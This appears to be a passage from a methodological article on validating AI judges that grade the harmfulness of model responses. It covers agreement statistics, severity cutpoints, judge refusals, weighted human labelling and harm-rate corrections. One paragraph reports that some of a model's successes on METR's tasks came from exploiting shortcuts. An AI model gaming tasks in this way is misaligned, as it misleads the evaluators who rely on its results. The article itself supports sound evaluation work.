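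When each judge has its own cutpoints, the cutpoint between harmless and mild is 2.20 for both, but the one between mild and severe is 2.94 for the human and 3.89 for the AI judge. Separate cutpoints also suit raters who use only the ends of a scale, like some of those described in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each wording of a single judge's prompt its own cutpoints and its own slope, which measures how strongly the scores respond to quality.

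Another option is to include an interaction between the judge and the kind of harm. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses one to compare nine AI models with people on 70 social media comments. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from its tone to whether it called for genocide. The regression, a many-facet Rasch model, has terms for the comment, question, rater and answer level, and it predicts the choice between neighbouring levels.

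All nine AI raters flagged comments more readily than the median person. But the interactions between rater and question showed that they were generally more lenient about dehumanisation, violence and genocide than their overall strictness predicted. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88 percent of each group agreed that it was violent, but 75 percent of the people also considered it genocidal, compared with 11 percent of the AI raters. An analysis with only one severity term per rater would class these models as strict and miss their leniency about genocide.

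On the violence question, the AI raters had an alpha of 0.758, but the Rasch model's thresholds between levels were out of order. At least one middle level was therefore never the most likely answer, however violent the comment. An ordered logistic regression keeps its cutpoints in order by design, so the same problem would appear only as a very narrow level.

None of these extensions reliably detects the coin-tossing judge from the constructed example. That judge uses each level as often as the human does, so its cutpoints match the human's. Giving each judge its own slope may not help either, because this judge separates harmless from harmful responses perfectly.

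Testing for leniency on severe cases can give a false positive. If an evaluator groups responses by one person's scores, the top group will include some that this person scored too high by chance, so even an unbiased judge will seem lenient on that group. *LLM Judges as Raters* avoids this problem on English essays by grouping them by one person's scores and comparing the AI judges' scores with a second person's. On two of the four essay sets, the judges still scored strong essays relatively low and weak ones relatively high. On one set there was no such pattern, and on another it was reversed.

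### Rare levels and starting assumptions

When severe scores are rare, the upper cutpoints are uncertain. If 2 of 200 responses are severe, the 95 percent interval for the true share runs from about 0.25 to 4 percent. Separate cutpoints for each judge increase the uncertainty, because each judge's upper cutpoint then depends on that judge's few severe scores.

With so little data, the result depends heavily on the priors, which set how plausible each value is before the model is fitted to any scores. *Skewed Score* centres its prior for the lowest cutpoint on −4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. When φ is 0, a cutpoint of −4 puts only 2 percent of responses in the lowest level. That is reasonable for answer quality, where the lowest level means completely off-topic. But if the lowest level means harmless and 90 percent of responses belong there, the lowest cutpoint must be 2.2 above φ. That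 gap is about six standard deviations from the value expected under the paper's combined priors for the cutpoint and the baseline.

An evaluator who copied these priors would therefore start almost certain that harmless responses are rare. Ford and colleagues instead centre their priors on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, which easily allows for most responses being harmless.

### Averages, plots and intraclass correlations

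Simpler calculations can often separate leniency from other disagreement. The table compares three invented judges with a human who gives the scores 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 equally often on a 1-to-10 harm scale. One judge always scores 2 points lower than the human. Another scores 2 points higher or lower at random. The third copies the human's scores but caps them at 5.

| | Always 2 lower | 2 higher or lower | Never above 5 |
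|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | −2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Limits of agreement | −2 to −2 | −3.9 to 3.9 | −2.2 to 1.0 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Scored 6 or higher (human: 40%) | 0% | 40% | 0% |

Bland and Altman's limits of agreement are the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95 percent of them should lie between these limits. The random judge's differences are not distributed this way, so its limits lie beyond any difference that occurs.

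The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is

V(items) / (V(items) + V(judges) + V(residual))

where V(items) is the variance between responses, V(judges) comes from steady differences between judges, and V(residual) is everything else. The version for consistency leaves out V(judges). Absolute agreement is 0.50 for both of the first two judges, so on its own it can't distinguish steady leniency from random disagreement. A gap between the two versions points to a difference in level. For the Portuguese essays, the published variances imply 0.60 for absolute agreement and 0.72 for consistency.

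A Bland–Altman plot shows each difference between two scores against their average. The judge that is always 2 lower appears as a flat line at −2. The judge that never goes above 5 has differences of zero for mild responses and increasingly negative ones for severe responses. An evaluator could see from this pattern that adding 0.6 to every score would make the scores that were already right too high.

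When harm scores are skewed, however, the limits of agreement can hide disagreement about the harmful responses, as can other statistics computed over every response. For the coin-tossing judge, the limits are ±0.44 levels across all 200 responses but ±1.39 levels among the 20 harmful ones.

*MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) applied these tools to an AI system that gives scores from 0 to 100 to reusable packages of instructions for medical research agents. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was 0.449 between the system and the average of two experts' scores, and 0.300 between the experts. A statistical test detected no consistent tendency for the system to score higher or lower than the experts (p = 0.613). But the differences had a standard deviation of 9.5, so the limits of agreement extend about 19 points either side of the average difference, which is more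 than the 10 or 15 points between the cutoffs for approving a package.

Even with no overall shift between the experts, one could still be more lenient than the other on some kinds of package and stricter on others. Agreement was 0.551 for packages that design studies and −0.567 for those that help with academic writing. "Expert 1" was two people, who rated 45 and 30 packages, so a single leniency figure would mix them.

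If a judge's leniency changes along the scale, an evaluator can fit a straight line that predicts human scores from the judge's scores. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) models the human score as α + β × the judge's score, plus noise. If β is 1, α is the steady difference between the two scores. Squeezing the judge's scores towards the middle raises β. For example, if a judge halves the distances between responses, β must be 2 to restore them. The paper instead interprets a β far below 1 as a sign of squeezing, but a β below 1 can mean that the judge's scores are noisy.

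Corrections like these can leave most of the error in place. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, subtracting the average difference between the judge's scores and the human scores, estimated from 100 essays, reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points out of 1000. Fitting a straight line instead reduced it to 154.

Simple averages can mislead when judges score different responses. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model scored by a lenient judge can outrank one scored by a strict judge, and recommends a regression with a judge term. This regression needs some responses scored by several judges, or some other link between the judges. Without such a link, as with the English and Spanish panels, the analyst has to assume that the panels are equally strict on average.

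## What a safety evaluation should report about its judges

Published guidance on AI evaluations often recommends checking the judge, but it rarely specifies which statistic to use or covers whether the judge grades severity correctly. Rao and Callison-Burch give the most detailed advice on statistics. In the 24 papers they audited, some researchers dropped ties, refusals and invalid answers, while others counted them as one of the valid labels. The researchers almost never presented this as a deliberate choice.

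Their eleven-item checklist starts with naming the scale. For yes-or-no labels, evaluators should report accuracy and kappa, at most one of the five correlations that are equal for such labels, and the confusion matrix or at least precision and recall. If a correlation is undefined because every item has the same label, they should give the counts and mark the result "not applicable". They should state how they treated abstentions, ties and invalid outputs, how often these occurred, and what share of the items the results cover. With three or more classes, they should publish the weights. They should also say whether they pooled or averaged the criteria. For a panel, they should give one agreement statistic and a confusion matrix for each judge.

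Rao and Callison-Burch wrote the checklist mainly for yes-or-no labels, so it has no item on severity. It also has no item on how well the human raters agree with each other.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI companies report chemical and biological tests of new models. Under this standard, if people graded the answers, the company should state how well they agreed. If an AI model graded them, the company should state whether anyone compared it with human graders or other AI graders. The summary checklist doesn't name a statistic for either comparison.

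Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) treats the severity of possible harm as part of what a safety evaluation measures. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a grant programme, is more specific about judges. It advises researchers to calibrate them against expert labels, report the agreement and read a sample of transcripts by hand, but it doesn't specify which agreement coefficient to use.

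The wellbeing guidance also recommends test cases of different severity, so that researchers can break down the results. If experts fix the severity of each case in advance, the judge only decides whether the response passes or fails. But then a clumsy reply and a lethal one to the same suicidal user count as the same failure. To tell them apart, researchers need to grade the severity of the responses too, and the guidance doesn't ask for agreement on those grades.

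OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers the claim under test, the tested system, its budget, the scoring method and checks for distorted results. It doesn't cover agreement between judges and people, although one of its examples is a good argument for having people check the scores. The evaluation group METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and excluding these reduced the estimate to about 6 hours.

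*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), measures AI judges by normalised mean absolute error, the average distance from the experts' scores as a fraction of the scale. GPT-4.1's error on responses from HarmBench was 0.098 with the original grading instructions and 0.469 after an automatic tool optimised them. Evaluators should therefore publish the judge's exact instructions and validate the judge again whenever the instructions change.

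Each HarmBench score, from 0 to 3, is the sum of three people's verdicts of 0 or 1, so it doesn't measure severity directly. A very dangerous response can score 2 because one person disagreed. Mean absolute error can also make a poor judge look good on skewed data. In the constructed example of 200 responses, a judge that called everything harmless would have a normalised error of only 0.075.

### What to publish about the coin-tossing judge

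A short table would be enough to warn readers about the coin-tossing judge, which guesses between mild and severe on the 20 harmful responses. The 95 percent intervals are approximate.

| What to report | Result |
|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa, all 200 responses | 0.89 (0.83 to 0.94) |
| Kappa, the 20 that both judges call harmful | 0 (−0.4 to 0.4) |
| Severe responses scored lower | 5 of 10 (24% to 76%) |
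| Mild responses scored as severe | 5 of 10 (24% to 76%) |
| Average difference, AI minus human | 0 |
| Responses without a score | 0 |

The full confusion matrix should accompany the table so that readers can calculate other coefficients or apply their own weights. It has only nine numbers for a three-level scale and 25 for a five-level one. It contains no dangerous text, so a company can publish it even when it has to keep the responses secret. When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent third party and publishing that party's statement.

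An evaluation should give the full name of every coefficient, including the weights or distance, because kappa or alpha for these 200 responses can range from 0.73 to 0.997 depending on that choice. The narrow interval around 0.89 is not reassuring, because it shows the precision of a figure that depends mostly on the harmless responses.

Kappa computed only on the responses that both sides call harmful would miss a different fault. Suppose a judge calls five of the ten severe responses harmless and grades all the others correctly. The grades match on all 15 responses that both sides call harmful, so kappa is 1, but the judge has missed half of the severe cases. The share of severe responses scored too low includes those five. The evaluation needs to report this share alongside the share of mild responses scored as severe, because a judge that calls every harmful response severe never scores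 a severe one too low.

The average difference between a judge's grades and the human's shows whether the judge is consistently lenient or strict, but evaluators should also report the difference at each level of harm. A judge that grades all 20 harmful responses as mild is only 0.05 levels below the human on average, but a full level below on the severe responses.

The table has no row for agreement between people because only one person scored the responses. If a second person disagreed with the first on 10 of the 20 harmful responses, the problem would probably be the harm scale or its instructions. If the two people agreed on 18 of them, with a kappa of about 0.80, the problem would be the AI judge. The comparison between people should use the same responses as the comparison with the AI judge, since a different mix of responses can change kappa even when the judges are equally good.

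### Responses that the judge doesn't score

An AI judge may refuse to assess a response, reply in the wrong format or say it doesn't have enough information. Evaluators can exclude these cases, count them as negative verdicts or keep them as a third category. Rao and Callison-Burch apply all three methods to the same table of 100 verdicts and get kappas of 0.42, 0.39 and 0.37.

The treatment of refusals can matter much more in a safety evaluation, because a judge may be most likely to refuse the worst material. Suppose an AI judge correctly grades the 180 harmless responses, the 10 mild ones and 2 of the 10 severe ones, but refuses to read the other 8. If the evaluator excludes the refusals, kappa is 1.00 and the judge has scored 96 percent of the responses. If the evaluation system treats unscored responses as harmless, the judge misses 80 percent of the severe cases, and kappa for harmful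 versus harmless is 0.73.

Reporting the 96 percent would help, but readers still wouldn't know that all of the missing scores are for severe responses. Evaluators should therefore break down the unscored responses by human grade. They should also calculate agreement using the real evaluation's rule for handling unscored responses. If people will review every response that the judge refuses to score, a refusal takes some of their time but doesn't hide any harm.

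### Separate criteria and honest intervals

When a judge answers several questions about each response, the evaluation should report agreement separately for each question. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, a judge answers two questions. The answer to the first is "yes" for 80 percent of responses, and the judge's kappa is 0.9. The answer to the second is "yes" for only 5 percent, and the kappa is 0.2. Pooling the verdicts gives a kappa of about 0.85, and averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. The kappa of 0.2 matters most if the second question is whether a response encourages suicide.

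An evaluation may also combine the answers into one verdict, for example by failing a response that fails on any question. Agreement on that verdict can differ from both the pooled and the average kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting all three when there are more than a few questions.

Intervals will also be too narrow if the calculation treats several verdicts on one response as independent. In the psychosis study by Reese and colleagues, each person gave seven verdicts on each of 64 responses. If a judge's errors on the same response had a correlation of 0.3, the 448 verdicts would carry only as much information as 448 / (1 + 6 × 0.3) = 160 independent ones.

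Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a bootstrap that resamples whole items. The evaluator randomly draws responses with replacement to make a sample as large as the original, keeping all the verdicts on each response together, and then calculates kappa. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the kappas form the interval. If several responses answer the same prompt, it is safer to draw prompts and keep all the responses to each one together. The psychosis study used only 16 user messages, so its results are less certain than they would be if its 448 verdicts were independent.

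### Finding enough severe responses

An interval of 24 to 76 percent is too wide to show whether a judge misses a quarter or three quarters of severe cases. To estimate a share near 50 percent to within 10 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² = 96 severe responses. If 5 percent of responses are severe, a random sample would need about 1,900 responses to include that many.

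Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex evaluations with long conversations and at least 1,000 for simpler ones. These minimums apply to the whole evaluation, not to checking the judge. With one response per item and 5 percent of responses severe, 100 items would yield about five severe responses and 1,000 items about 50, which is enough for a margin of error of about 14 points.

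It's much more efficient to have people label a larger share of the responses that are likely to be severe, then weight the results to match the full set. The AI judge's scores can guide the selection, as in this invented example with 20,000 responses.

| AI judge's score | Responses | Labelled by people | Severe, according to people | Estimated severe in full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 18,000 | 200 | 1 | 90 |
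| Mild | 1,000 | 200 | 90 | 450 |
| Severe | 1,000 | 200 | 110 | 550 |

The 600 labelled responses include 201 severe ones, while a random sample of 600 would contain about 33. Each labelled response in the first row represents 90 responses, and each one in the other rows represents five. With these weights, the judge correctly scores 550 of an estimated 1,090 severe responses, or 50 percent, compared with 110 of 201, or 55 percent, without them.

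The sample must include responses that the judge rated harmless. Without the first row, the judge would seem to have rated every severe response as harmful. But this row is also the largest source of uncertainty, because finding one severe response in 200 gives a 95 percent interval of 16 to 500 in the full set. The judge would have rated 54 percent of severe responses correctly at the lower limit and 37 percent at the upper limit. An evaluator with money for a few hundred more labels should spend most of it on responses the judge rated harmless, even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

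Evaluators can also write severe examples, as Rohlfs and colleagues did for MagicSchool's judges. With little effort, they can then check whether a change to the judge has made it miss obvious failures. But written examples may be easier to recognise than real ones, so they don't replace the weighted sample.

### Correcting the harm rate for judge errors

Human labels can also correct the headline harm rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

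true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate from the observed rate, and the denominator is Youden's J. The constructed judge from earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, flags 5.85 percent of responses. The formula gives a true harm rate of (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.01, or 1 percent.

In practice, the error rates are estimates too, and the interval has to include their uncertainty. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

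( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + x² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ) / J²

Here p is the observed rate, x is the corrected rate, n is the number of responses the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of responses that people labelled harmless and harmful. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 responses and people label another 2,000 chosen at random, 20 of which are harmful. The corrected rate is 1 percent, plus or minus about 1.25 percentage points, so the interval includes zero. Most of this uncertainty comes from the middle term, even though it is based on 1,980 harmless responses.

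The AI judge makes the estimate worse in this case. If the evaluator ignored the judge and counted the harmful responses among those 2,000, the margin would be about 0.44 points.

Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected AI judge beats human labels alone, given the same number of human labels and unlimited judge scores. The constructed judge would meet this condition only if the true harm rate were between about 8 and 87 percent. They also tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

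A method called PPI++ makes better use of a weak judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

The second part adjusts for a labelled sample that happens to contain more or fewer flagged responses than usual. The method chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. With unlimited judge scores, the variance drops by a fraction equal to the square of the phi coefficient between the judge's labels and the human labels. At 1 percent harm, the constructed judge reduces the variance by 13 percent, which narrows the margin only from 0.44 to 0.41 percentage points. If the judge passed 99.9 percent of harmless responses instead of 95 percent, the variance would drop by 81 percent and the margin would be 0.19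 points.

Both methods depend on how evaluators chose the labelled sample. PPI++ is biased if the harm rate in that sample differs from the rate in the full set, so an evaluator who deliberately added severe responses must weight them. The 1978 formula corrects for a different harm rate, but not for a different mix of harms. If a judge catches severe responses more reliably than mild ones, a sample with too many severe ones will make the judge's sensitivity look too high.

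The two purposes also require labelling different mixes of responses. A check on severity grades needs many severe responses, but correcting a low harm rate depends mainly on knowing the false-alarm rate. For the constructed judge, Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb for getting the narrowest interval from a fixed number of labels gives about 11 harmless responses to each harmful one. Minimising the variance formula directly gives about 72 to 1. The ratios differ because the rule uses the judge's observed harm rate in place of the much lower true rate.

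### When the correction fails

When harm is rare, a small error in a judge's estimated specificity can make the corrected harm rate wrong by more than the true rate itself. If the evaluator estimates the constructed judge's specificity as 0.96 instead of 0.95, the corrected harm rate is 2.2 percent instead of 1 percent. If the estimate is 0.94, the corrected rate is below zero.

The correction can also reverse a comparison between two models if the judge makes different errors on each. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. Mistral Large judged whether answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B were correct. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

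| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| 1978 formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| 1978 formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

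Gemma was better at biology, but the judge's raw verdicts favoured Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made this mistake more than twice as large. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

In mathematics, the difference in J could have been due to chance, so an evaluator might have thought it safe to use the same error rates for both models. Doing so gave Qwen a clear lead, although the models were practically equal. Fiedler therefore calls J and the difference in J warning signals rather than acceptance criteria.

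Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains unbiased when the harm rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler's results give reason to doubt that they do when the tested model changes. Those results don't come from a safety test, but in the jailbreak study the HarmBench judge's accuracy also varied by as much as 13 points between Llama and Gemma. Evaluators who compare models should label some responses from each model and report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each, with intervals. They should also say whether the published harm rates are raw or corrected. If the error rates clearly differ between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

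The coin-tossing judge labels about half of the harmful responses severe regardless of how many actually are, so no correction can recover the true severity counts from its labels. A correction works only if the judge applies "severe" to severe responses more often than to mild ones, and it requires more human labels as that difference shrinks.

### Fixed cut-offs

Evaluators often treat a kappa of 0.6 or 0.8 as good enough. As harm becomes rarer, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would pass both cut-offs, then only 0.6, then neither, without any change in how it judges. The coin-tossing judge passes 0.6 with every version of kappa and 0.8 with linear or quadratic weights.

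Automated essay scoring traditionally demands more. It requires a minimum quadratic weighted kappa, and it limits both the difference between the average human and machine scores and how far human–machine agreement may fall below agreement between two people. These extra tests would catch a lenient judge, or one much less consistent than people. But the coin-tosser would probably pass them, because its quadratic kappa is 0.89 and its average is the same as the human's. If two people had a quadratic kappa of 0.95 with each other, the judge would be only 0.06 behind. The combination suits essays better because their grades are usually spread over the scale, while most safety scores are at the bottom.

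Setting limits before collecting the data still makes sense, because otherwise evaluators can decide afterwards that whatever they found is acceptable. The limits should apply to the errors that matter for the decision. For example, an evaluator might require the judge to score no more than 10 percent of severe responses too low. If the judge makes no such error on 29 randomly chosen severe responses, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the true share is below 10 percent. If it makes one error, the evaluator needs a sample of 46 for the same confidence.

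The right limit, like the right weights, depends on how the scores are used. A judge that scores 10 percent of severe responses as mild may be acceptable if people read every response it flags, but not if the company acts only on the severe scores.

### Cost and the people who read the responses

The main argument against all this labelling is that it takes time and money. Dev and colleagues estimate that an AI judge takes less than a thousandth of the time, and less than a thousandth of the money, that nonexpert graders do. They recommend using AI judges to replace or supplement such graders, and encourage developers to check the judges against domain experts first. But they compared AI judges with nonexperts only on essays and biology answers, with three people for each, and not on the HarmBench safety data.

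The nonexperts took about four hours to grade 48 biology answers, or about five minutes per answer. At that speed, two people who each labeled all 600 responses in the weighted sample would need 100 hours in total. To find as many severe responses by random sampling, they would need to label about 3,700 responses, which would take more than 600 hours.

The second person doesn't have to read every response. To measure agreement on severity, a second opinion is most useful on the responses that the first person or the AI judge called harmful, plus a random sample of the rest. These responses also need weights, or the overall human–human kappa will be based on a different mix of responses from the AI judge's kappa.

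The weighted sample is quicker to read but more unpleasant, because a third of its responses are severe, compared with about one in twenty in a random sample. Evaluators can divide the severe responses among more people, mix them with harmless ones and let raters skip whatever they don't want to read. They should record which responses raters skip, because those will often be the worst. If evaluators drop the skipped responses, the agreement figures will leave out the judge's mistakes on them.
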